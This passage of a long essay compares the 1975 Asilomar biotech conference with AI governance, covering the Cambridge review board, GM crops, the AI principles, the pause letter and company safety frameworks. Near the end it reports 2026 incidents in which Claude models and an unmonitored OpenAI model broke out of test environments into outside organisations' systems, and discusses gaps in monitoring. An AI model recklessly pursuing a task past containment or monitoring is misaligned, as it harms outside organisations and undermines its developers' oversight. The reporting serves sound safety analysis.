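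- **Futures.** New technologies change what people regard as a normal life, so a society should discuss which changes it wants. Prenatal testing let parents avoid having a seriously ill child, but disability groups feared that others would come to see their members as accidents who should never have been born.
- **Distribution.** Insulin was the first big medical product of recombinant DNA, and 35 years later some Americans still could not afford it.
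- **Trust.** Scientists have to keep earning it. Under threat of legislation, the NIH added a few public representatives to its advisory committee. Later James Watson set aside money from the Human Genome Project for research on ethics, partly so that nobody could call him "a closet eugenicist".
- **Provisionality.** People learn what they think of a technology by living with it, so governments should keep returning to the question of what the risks are. They should also be able to refuse. In 2011, 11 members of Germany's national ethics council wanted to prohibit the genetic testing of embryos before implantation, against a majority of 13 who would allow it under tight restrictions.

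The price of insulin is a weak criticism of the Asilomar conference, because molecular biologists had no control over American drug pricing. The essay is more convincing on how an early definition of the problem can persist. Jasanoff and her co-authors see the influence of Asilomar in the Reagan administration's decision to regulate the products of genetic engineering under existing laws and not to regulate the process. Research continued with almost no oversight beyond the rules on containment.

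Ten years later, Hurlbut (2025) made the criticism about trust more bluntly in *Taking responsibility*. He accepts that self-regulation may win public acquiescence in the short run, but says it has ultimately produced "reactive distrust".

### The Cambridge review board

In Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, the public did get a say. In February 1976 Harvard used the classified advertisements of a local paper to announce a public meeting about a new laboratory, without mentioning recombinant DNA. It planned to build the laboratory to the P3 standard, the second-highest level of physical containment. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025) describes how a cover story in a Boston weekly that June alerted the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting with Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking.

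The city council held two hearings in front of overflow crowds. At the second, on 7 July, it voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and agreed to set up a review board.

The city manager, James Sullivan, explained his choice of members in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). Some people had suggested a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens. Sullivan thought the partisans would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. Others wanted scientists, but scientists were the ones arguing about the hazard, and he doubted he could find any who knew the subject and had not already made up their minds.

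He chose residents instead. They included a structural engineer, a businessman who had been mayor, a former councillor, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a member of a neighbourhood committee, and a nurse. Another member was a doctor certified in infectious diseases, the kind of expert Ephraim Anderson had found scarce at Asilomar. The board was not entirely free of people with prior views, since it also included the historian Sheldon Krimsky, whom Scheffler describes as aligned with Science for the People.

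The members could hire consultants and ask Harvard and MIT for reports. They ran the inquiry as a "citizens' court" and wanted the research proven safe for the city beyond all reasonable doubt. In January 1977 they recommended allowing the research in P3 laboratories under the NIH rules, with some additions. Dalton reported in the Harvard student newspaper (*DNA, Eventually*) that the main addition was that every P3 experiment should use bacteria weakened at least to the EK2 standard.

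The council adopted the proposals in February. The city banned P4 work and set up its own biohazards committee. It also required universities to train laboratory workers in safety and to put technicians on their safety committees. The National Library of Medicine notes that these requirements went beyond the national guidelines.

George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, both praised the board's work. Meselson's one reservation was that the rules were strict enough for P4 experiments. But David Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that the city had forbidden work the NIH allowed.

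Many scientists had feared that public involvement would end in a ban, but the board came to nearly the same conclusion as the scientists at Asilomar. It also set aside many of the same questions. It treated the "philosophical issues" raised by genetic engineering as outside its remit because the city had asked only about public health. Bringing in laypeople therefore did not by itself widen the agenda.

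The residents asked about local conditions that the scientists had not considered. Vellucci wanted to know what the laboratories would pour into the sewers. When the biotechnology company Biogen applied to open a site in 1980, the reconvened board found that many nearby buildings had century-old wooden sewer pipes, which were notorious for leaking into basements. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste before releasing it. In June 1982 a Biogen technician mistakenly poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, and the company's president took water samples from the drains.

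The regulations did not drive the industry away. One Biogen executive preferred Cambridge to its neighbours because "the battle […] has been fought" there. The Genetics Institute first tried Somerville, a neighbouring city with no rules, where about 200 residents turned out and officials refused it a permit. It opened in Boston and then moved to Cambridge. By 2024, about ninety communities around Boston had passed their own rules, and the area has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world.

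Scheffler argues that the regulations helped the industry by making the politics predictable. They may have, but Biogen's advisers also insisted on being close to Harvard and MIT, so companies might have come regardless of the rules.

The Somerville case also complicates Hurlbut's account of distrust. At a meeting there, an alderman asked how residents were supposed to feel about a technique that had frightened scientists five years earlier. He seems to have remembered the warning better than the later reassurance. Scientists who raise an alarm in public can create distrust even if they include everyone in later discussions.

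### Did Asilomar cause the fight over GM crops?

Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha's largest claim in the 2015 essay is that, in the conflict over genetically modified crops, citizens around the world reopened the questions Asilomar had excluded. Activists tore up research plots, consumers boycotted products, and the United States took Europe to the World Trade Organization.

People argued about the release of modified organisms, the ownership of seed and the effect on farmers, none of which the conference had tried to settle. But they might have argued about these subjects even if it had.

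Conflict over GM crops was much fiercer in some countries than in others. Plantae's *Global Differences in Regulation of Genetically Modified Crops* lists 75.4 million hectares of GM crops in the United States, 67.9 million in Brazil and 23.8 million in Argentina, while in the European Union only Spain and Portugal grow them consistently. The conference shaped rules most directly in the United States, yet GM crops became mainstream there. Medicine also fits the essay's argument poorly. The organisers left ethics and patents out of the discussion of drugs too, yet the essay acknowledges that genetic engineering won more acceptance in medicine than in farming.

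In India, regulators approved GM cotton in 2002 but took another twenty years to clear the first GM food crop for environmental release. The India Forum's *Regulating GM Crops in India* reports the scholar Aniket Aga's view that opposition to GM crops arose within India and did not simply imitate campaigns in richer countries.

Ludlow and colleagues blame the conflict on a move away from Asilomar's narrow, evidence-based approach, which they think worked until about 2000. Governments then agreed the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on moving modified organisms across borders. It lets countries consider social and economic effects, and activists used it to block GM crops. In their comparison, 19 of 49 countries that had joined the protocol grew GM crops, compared with five of six that had not. They admit that this doesn't prove the treaty was the cause. Countries that were already wary of the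 crops were probably keener to join.

Their claims about safety have stronger support. A National Academies panel reviewed over 900 publications in 2016 and found no credible evidence that GM foods were less safe than others. But that finding doesn't address other concerns, such as objections to a company owning the seed. Ludlow and colleagues want such concerns kept out of safety regulation, partly because nobody has a sound method for assessing many of them. They also come close to the critics' view when they call the growing complexity of regulation predictable, given that the scientists had set aside moral objections in 1975 and the organisms later left the laboratory.

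The conflict would probably have come anyway once companies began selling patented seed. Critics can still say that it caught governments unprepared, since American activists had to sue before officials would produce environmental impact statements that the law already required. But after the conference, governments had about twenty years before the first large plantings to take up the questions it had left out, and it seems unfair to blame Berg for how they used that time.

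Shobita Parthasarathy, who criticised the lead specialist in Flint, makes a related argument in a *Science* editorial, summarised in the Ford School's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025). She says poorer countries saw the problem differently and developed their own ways of governing it. Civil society groups consulted farmers, and some governments contested patents or banned certain uses. She argues that Western scientists dismissed these responses and so missed a chance to see how the technology was connected to economics and culture.

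The 1975 participants included Soviet, Japanese and French scientists, among others, so the summary is wrong to describe them as American and British. Nobody came from Africa, Latin America or India. Parthasarathy's argument is strongest as a case for asking people from the missing regions for their views, because nobody could have guessed their answers. Brazil and Argentina, for example, later became two of the largest growers of GM crops.

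### The gene-edited twins

In March 2015 Berg, Baltimore and others proposed a worldwide moratorium on heritable changes to the human genome. On 25 November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced on YouTube that he had edited the genomes of twin girls, Lulu and Nana, who had already been born. ASU Now's *Shocking announcement of world's 1st gene-edited babies ushers in brave new world* (2018) reported the news from Hong Kong, where scientists were gathering for an international summit on human genome editing.

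The 1974 moratorium probably held partly because few laboratories could then do the work, and their leaders mostly knew one another. CRISPR, the editing method He Jiankui used, is cheap and far more widely available, so a single researcher who ignores his colleagues can do a lot. It was the state that punished He, when a Chinese court sent him to prison in 2019. His case was a failure of self-governance, though a law can't stop every determined person either.

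Hurlbut and his colleagues at the Global Observatory for Genome Editing held their own summit in May 2025 as an alternative to scientists' summits. It was meant to bring religious, cultural and political perspectives into the discussion of technologies that might alter what it means to be human, according to ASU News' *ASU to co-host international summit on genome editing* (2025).

### Asilomar again, with more people

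In 2000 one of the few non-scientists from the original conference brought many of its leaders back to Asilomar, along with historians and ethicists. He wrote for the Genetic Literacy Project that they agreed the first meeting had succeeded only because the organisers had limited the questions to safety.

For the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference, in February 2025, new organisers invited a broader group than the original meeting had. The 300 invitees came from six continents and included social scientists, activists, members of Indigenous communities and a ballet company. About a fifth were younger researchers. Even so, an African participant writing for ISAAA AfriCenter reported being one of only a few from the continent. Participants worked on five themes, including biological weapons, synthetic cells and the release of engineered organisms.

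The historian Matthew Cobb, who attended, writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025) that nobody debated human genetic engineering. Nobody debated gene drives either, although some of their critics were present. Gene drives spread a modification through a wild population and could wipe out malarial mosquitoes in a region. There was little talk of experiments that make viruses more dangerous, although the organisers had wanted them discussed. The open agenda also left gaps, but this time they were unplanned.

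The meeting produced no joint statement. Participants spent three months drafting and revising what they called "entreaties", and the organisers published any endorsed by at least 10% of attendees (about 30 people). Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that 27 passed. One condemns biological weapons, and another proposes ways to assess the risk of releasing organisms. Two entreaties on the use of genetic engineering in conservation set out the arguments on both sides and express hope for later agreement.

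Brigitte Nerlich compares the two meetings in Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025*. The narrow group of scientists who met in 1975 bound themselves with a promise about their own conduct, which the NIH could turn into rules for the whole field. The more inclusive 2025 meeting produced entreaties, which ask others to act. Their signatories promised nothing, so a regulator has nothing to ratify. Nerlich welcomes the 2025 meeting's honesty about disagreement but thinks it let everyone put off responsibility.

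The difference may be due mainly to who had the power to restrain research, rather than to inclusion. The participants in 1975 could promise to restrain themselves because they ran the laboratories, and they badly wanted to end a moratorium. Historians and dancers have no experiments to give up. Most members of the Cambridge board had no laboratories either, but its recommendations bound Harvard and MIT within weeks because the city council could make them law.

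## How did Asilomar become a model for governing AI?

AI researchers have twice met at Asilomar to discuss the dangers of their own field. The first meeting, in February 2009, was part of a study by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University co-chaired the panel (Conn, 2017, *Beneficial AI 2017*) and chose Asilomar for its association with Berg's meeting. Berg's committee had raised an alarm, but most of the AI panel doubted that people would lose control of intelligent machines on a large scale. The panel suggested explaining to outsiders why scientists were comfortable, an approach that closely resembles the deficit model.

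The next organisers were more worried. The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others started the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, in 2014. The institute brought AI researchers to Puerto Rico in January 2015. Elon Musk gave US$10 million for research grants.

### Grace's study of the 1975 conference

Later in 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that worked on keeping advanced AI under human control, published Katja Grace's study of Asilomar as a case of risk reduction. Grace asked how closely the conference resembled efforts to prepare for AI, whether it had succeeded, and what people working on AI could learn from it.

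Grace started from reasons for pessimism about AI safety that came up in a conversation with Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Work on a danger looks unpromising if the danger is new and hard to predict, few eminent scientists worry about it, and the remedies have no other use. It looks even less promising if nobody can tell whether the work is helping and it has to begin fifteen years or more in advance. Grace found that Asilomar shared several of these problems, but leading molecular biologists ran it, and they were worried about experiments they could already do.

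Eminent AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio now warn about extinction, and companies worry about the models they are about to train, so the analogy is stronger where Grace found it weakest. But she also thought the biologists had benefited from working in a small field with little commercial involvement, and AI has since become larger and more commercial, which weakens the analogy.

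Grace concluded that the conference met its immediate aims but averted no disaster, since there was hardly any danger. She was less sure that the precautions would have worked against a real danger. The weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than their designers believed. She also imagined a laboratory that lets an organism escape about once a month. Halving the chance of escape is a real improvement if the organism causes stomach aches, but if it would destroy civilisation, the precautions delay that by only about a month.

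It was also unclear to her whether the scientists would have shut down a large part of their field if it had looked dangerous. They tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were not. Even Robert Pollack, who had telephoned Berg to object, said he would probably have rationalised his worries away if his own work had been at stake. This seems to count against any arrangement in which a company judges its own models.

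### The 23 principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute followed the Puerto Rico meeting with one at Asilomar. Conn lists about 160 attendees, roughly as many as in 1975. They included the heads of OpenAI and DeepMind, senior researchers from Google and Facebook, economists, philosophers and Grace. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, spoke on a panel about what could go wrong with very capable AI.

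The organisers had drawn up a list of principles from published reports and revised it after surveying the people they had invited. At the meeting, small groups rewrote the principles, sometimes producing several versions of the same one. The organisers then polled everyone on each version and kept the 23 principles that at least 90% supported, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

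Some of the 23 principles cover subjects that the organisers in 1975 had kept off the agenda. One is that an arms race in autonomous weapons should be avoided, and another is that everyone should share in the prosperity AI creates. But the principles are far vaguer than the 1975 rules. A biologist who wanted to copy frog DNA could look up what kind of laboratory to use, while the principle that highly autonomous systems should align with human values doesn't explain how an AI developer could test for this. There was also no funder ready to withhold money to enforce the principles, as the NIH had been with the 1975 rules.

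A 90% threshold also favours wording that people can accept for different reasons. Dan Weld, a computer scientist who signed, agreed with the principle that nobody should make strong assumptions about the limits of future AI, but thought it distracted from more immediate problems such as job losses.

The organisers posted most of the talks online but discouraged attendees from reporting who had said what, according to Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017). Alexander saw the event as a very successful attempt to make superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) a normal subject for AI researchers to discuss. Sceptics could come for the sessions on jobs and biased algorithms and hear respected colleagues take the danger from superintelligence seriously.

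### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. The letter cited the Asilomar principles, and more than 30,000 people signed it, including Musk, although he registered a new AI company that same month. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, and no major lab paused.

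The 1974 letter had worked differently because signatories such as Boyer and Cohen were giving up their own experiments, whereas most signatories of the 2023 letter had no large model to stop training.

### Blue and Hogan's critique

In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) treat the 2017 conference, the principles and the pause letter as one process modelled on the original Asilomar. They claim that this process set the agenda in favour of longtermism, restricted public engagement and increased industry's control over AI governance.

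Blue and Hogan argue that talk of superintelligence and extinction diverted attention from harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination and surveillance, and from the companies responsible. The 1975 organisers had at least concentrated on laboratory safety, which scientists understood. Alexander's account supports the idea that the organisers of the AI conference wanted to change what researchers talked about. But superintelligence took up only one afternoon of the programme, which also included sessions on the economy, law and ethics, so it did not crowd out everything else.

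Blue and Hogan are wrong to attribute effective altruism to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to describe it as a belief in creating wealth for the public good. It is a movement that tries to work out how to help others as much as possible, and a group in Oxford that included the philosopher William MacAskill chose the name in 2011. The correct history would have supported their argument better, because MacAskill and his co-founder Toby Ord both attended the 2017 conference.

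Their claim about public engagement is largely right. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* describes the institute's events as "invite-only conferences with AI experts", and nobody else could shape the agenda. But some of their facts are again unreliable. They put attendance at over 1,000, about six times the number on Conn's list, which makes the meeting sound less exclusive than it was. They name Meredith Whittaker among six absent critics, but she is in the group photograph. The other five do seem to have been absent. They also list the Distributed AI Research Institute as absent, but it did not exist until 2021.

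On industry control, they quote Berg's 2008 warning that it would be too late for this kind of self-governance once corporate scientists dominated a field. Companies had a much larger presence in 2017 than in 1975, but commercial interests were also involved in the original conference, as Stanford's patent application shows. Grace found that biotechnology companies followed the NIH guidelines more rigorously than most universities, although nobody required them to.

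However, the pause letter was public, anyone could sign it, and it was not a plea for self-regulation. Its signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not quickly agree to one. They also called for new regulators and liability for harm caused by AI, and said that unelected technology leaders should not make the decisions about such systems. Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, made a similar argument in February 2026, saying that people's safety must not depend on a company's internal policy.

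This is a good answer to the charge of industry control. Blue and Hogan say that a pause conflicts with the industry's pursuit of profit, so the call for one is hard to explain as serving the industry. The answer is weaker on public engagement, because people who add their names to a finished text have no say in what it contains. Blue and Hogan object to the letter's aim of giving society "a chance to adapt" because it leaves the public to adjust to AI rather than decide what it is for.

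### Why historians doubt self-policing

The historians Aidinoff and Kaiser argue in *We've Been Here Before* that people who cite Asilomar forget what came after it. They describe the scientists' rules as a small part of a longer negotiation in American cities including Cambridge, Ann Arbor, Princeton and Berkeley. This may understate the scientists' influence, since the Cambridge board kept most of their rules.

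Their less familiar example comes from nuclear physics. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing research on nuclear fission. Some refused, and he had no way to compel them. Soviet physicists noticed that papers on fission were disappearing from a leading American journal, took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed their government harder to act. A voluntary pause can therefore alert the rivals it is meant to hold back.

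*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, a shorter version of Aidinoff and Kaiser's argument in *Issues in Science and Technology*, adds the example of the polygraph, or lie detector. American judges mostly kept its results out of court, and scientists repeatedly criticised it. Yet by 1983 employers outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year. Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude that scientists are poor at predicting what people will do with an invention, so scientists can't be expected to know where its limits should lie. They want regular reviews, and they want people outside research to take part in oversight.

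The same history also shows risks in the alternative to expert-led governance. After World War II, the US government took control of nuclear research, and officials used secrecy rules to silence critics. The polygraph spread partly because the public liked it.

### Anthropic's delay

In September 2026 Amodei (2026), now the chief executive of Anthropic, said in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pausing made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still opposed a general halt but announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights,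 the files a thief would need to copy it. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to work such as alignment.

| | 1974 moratorium | 2026 delay |
|---|---|---|
| Who stopped | Laboratories around the world | Anthropic |
| What they stopped | Two types of experiment | Pretraining of one model |
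| For how long | About seven months, until Asilomar | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Who could check | Other scientists, informally | Anthropic's staff and perhaps its outside evaluators |

Nobody inspected laboratories in 1974 either, but biologists had little reason to do a forbidden experiment secretly, because they could not publish it without being caught. A company can profit from an AI model without publishing how or when it trained the model.

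A reader raised this problem in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggesting that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would surely expose a fake pause.

Amodei's answer to the problem of verification is to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Such a team could probably tell whether a training run had started, but the public would have to take its word for much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up the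 company's research, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said that the missing details could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions.

The delay may not gain much time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer pause, estimates from its model that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. Anthropic is also experimenting with waiting 14 days before it uses a new model for capabilities research. The group expects this to have a larger effect, delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the practice continued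 as AI took over more of the research.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, since a delay can erase much of a company's lead without slowing the field by more than a few days. A delay could also be worthwhile if it makes the weights harder to steal.

The biologists at Asilomar wrote their own rules partly to keep legislators away. Amodei, by contrast, wants legislation, including compulsory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models. He also wants states to remain free to set stricter rules in most areas and companies to remain liable for harm, according to passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Unlike a voluntary delay, a law would also bind Anthropic's competitors, which would help Anthropic because it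 has just slowed down.

Employees of the leading AI companies had already written in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatories, that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. Unlike Berg's committee, they did not offer to stop any of their own work in the meantime.

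## Do AI companies' threat models repeat the narrowing at Asilomar?

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, policies that tie dangerous capabilities to tests and required safeguards. Anthropic released the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. The approach resembles the 1975 Asilomar rules, under which biologists estimated the risk of an experiment and chose barriers to match. The frameworks depend on threat models, so a harm missing from those models is unlikely to delay a release.

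### From threat to safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the easiest to follow from start to finish. One threat it covers is a person with basic scientific training who uses a chatbot to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI deals with this threat in four steps.

1. Staff write a threat model, which describes how the novice could cause mass harm with the model's help. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews and approves it.
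2. Staff set a capability threshold. A model reaches "High" if it gives the novice meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer.
3. Testers check for that capability. They run automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. If the scores pass a preset mark, the advisory group can ask for slower checks, such as laboratory studies.
4. Staff choose safeguards and measure how well they work. OpenAI may not release a High model until the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. They might include refusals that are hard to get round, monitoring, or access for trusted users only. The advisory group makes a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decides.

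OpenAI also has a "Critical" threshold, which a model would reach if, for example, it could help an expert create a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones. OpenAI is then supposed to halt development until it has specified good enough safeguards.

The tests can't determine how much help is "meaningful" or how much remaining risk is acceptable, so somebody has to decide. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework isn't much of a commitment, because OpenAI doesn't state how sure it has to be that a safeguard works. The 2021 baseline seems a good choice, because it stops OpenAI from arguing that a new model adds little to last year's chatbots. But OpenAI allows itself to weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to say so publicly and stay more protective than the competitor.

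Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. The first covers known chemical and biological weapons that a novice might make, and the second covers new ones that would otherwise take a world-leading specialist. The third covers AI that is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and is in a position to carry out serious sabotage. The fourth covers AI that can automate research, above all AI research.

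Anthropic no longer fixes the tests in advance. Every three to six months its staff write a Risk Report, which sets out the evidence on each threat and argues that the benefits justify the remaining risk. For the threat of a novice with a weapon, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, including filters that screen conversations and rewards for outsiders who get past them. It has also tried to automate the outsiders' work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a comparison between an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons filters and the reward programmes it ran from April to September 2026. The company judged that it had met its goal of matching or beating the outsiders' combined findings.

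### What became of the AI Safety Levels?

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted its models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of American laboratories. Biosafety levels run from 1 to 4 and derive partly from the P1 to P4 containment levels in the 1976 NIH guidelines. ASL-1 was for systems that pose no serious danger, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, and ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of a catastrophe. Anthropic left the higher levels for later. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause if it couldn't put a level's safeguards in place before reaching that level.

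Anthropic has since dropped most of this. In October 2024 it redefined an ASL as a set of safeguards and stopped using the term for models. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level in advance, because dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It now uses ASLs only to describe protections it already has. It considers a list of controls too rigid for more capable models, and thinks a developer should instead make a strong argument that the model is safe.

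Anthropic's objection to rigid lists of safeguards is reasonable. Biologists could prescribe gloves and airlocks because they knew how microbes escape from laboratories, but nobody has a comparable list for a model that can search for ways to escape. However, assessing a safety argument takes more judgment than checking whether a laboratory has an airlock. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, normally make that judgment.

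The February 2026 rewrite also changed the promise to pause. Earlier versions committed Anthropic not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The company now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

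### Which harms count?

OpenAI's framework covers "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a risk with thresholds and regular tests only if the risk is also plausible, measurable and new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and its effects would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

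These conditions keep the list short, but they exclude some harms for reasons that have little to do with how severe they are. Emotional dependence on a chatbot builds up over weeks, so it would probably fail the last condition even if it affected millions of people. Discrimination would be hard to classify as new. A risk can fail the measurability condition because nobody has yet worked out how to measure it. OpenAI keeps a second list of risks that need more research, but that list is also about severe harm.

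The table compares OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's current policy with the version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework from September 2025.

| Harm | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No longer named | Under research | Threshold |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
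| Automated AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Misaligned AI | Threshold | Under research | Exploratory threshold |
| Large-scale manipulation | No threshold | Dropped in April 2025 | Added in September 2025 |
| Dependence, discrimination, job losses | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

The row on manipulation is the most revealing because OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions in 2025. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had a threshold for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. The company removed it in 2025, saying that persuasion didn't meet its criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It kept its ban on using its products for political manipulation. Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that society could not cope with a model that persuasive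 even if people knew it was coming. Five months later, Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own framework. The two companies were looking at similar technology, so they probably disagree about what a framework is for.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) restored manipulation as a risk category in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. The framework has risk tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control, the same four categories as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Independent experts wrote that code after taking comments from about a thousand participants, including civil society groups. This is decent evidence for the STS view that a company working alone will define risks more narrowly than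 a wider group would, though OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework its foundation.

Companies have also widened the range of issues they address without a law requiring it. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, yet in April 2026 it restricted a model because of its hacking ability, under Project Glasswing. It is also working on a policy on how fast AI development should go, due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

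None of the three frameworks has a threshold for who profits from AI, who loses work to it, or whether people want it built. The organisers of Asilomar in 1975 left out similar questions. Anthropic's framework comes closest with its threshold for automated research, which the company fears could upset the global balance of power. At that threshold, Anthropic recommends controls on misuse that hold even against a company's own chief executive, which goes further than a purely self-serving document would.

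### Who draws up the list?

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approves that company's threat models, and OpenAI draws on academics, other specialists and the US government "where appropriate". Neither company has to ask people outside these groups which harms to cover.

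The companies also borrow from each other. OpenAI credits Meta's framework with helping to shape its five conditions, and Anthropic's policy with the idea of separate reports on capabilities and safeguards. Borrowing a good method is sensible, but it can also leave several frameworks with the same gap.

A company can even change who is supposed to enforce its framework without outsiders knowing much about it. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

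Anthropic's outside reviewers have more independence than anyone had at Asilomar. They cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they can publish criticism of it. But they must be experienced in evaluating dangerous AI capabilities, and Anthropic first asks them whether a Risk Report has enough information to assess "the identified risks". They are free to object that a risk is missing, but Anthropic's list of questions doesn't include whether one is.

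Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims, in about two pages, that "threat modeling is sufficient". The claim is in the chapter on misaligned AI, so it concerns how a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. A reviewer could dispute it without considering what other harms matter.

### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026 several companies found that models they were testing had got out of their test environments. These incidents are the best available evidence on whether AI developers can rely on containment.

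Anthropic described four incidents of its own in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September. Testers had told Claude models that they were working in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet, and the models broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had recklessly pursued their tasks and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

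So two barriers failed. The test was not kept separate from the outside world, and the model did not stop when there were signs that the targets were real. A well-aligned model would be a second barrier, like the weakened bacteria Sydney Brenner proposed. Developers have a harder job than Brenner did, because they want a model that is extremely capable inside the test and harmless outside it.

An unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. The model that escaped was unmonitored. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), chief scientist Jakub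 Pachocki said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI responded by pausing one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and isolating its research systems more strictly. It also extended its monitoring, which uses about a fifth as much computing power as what it monitors. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

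OpenAI's 2025 framework had already warned that a model good at hacking might get past the barriers and monitoring meant to contain it, but the company underestimated how close that danger was. More cautious monitoring would have helped, and so might an outsider with the authority to ask why some runs were not monitored at all. A broader list of harms would not have helped, because the company had already identified this one.

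### The system-safety critique

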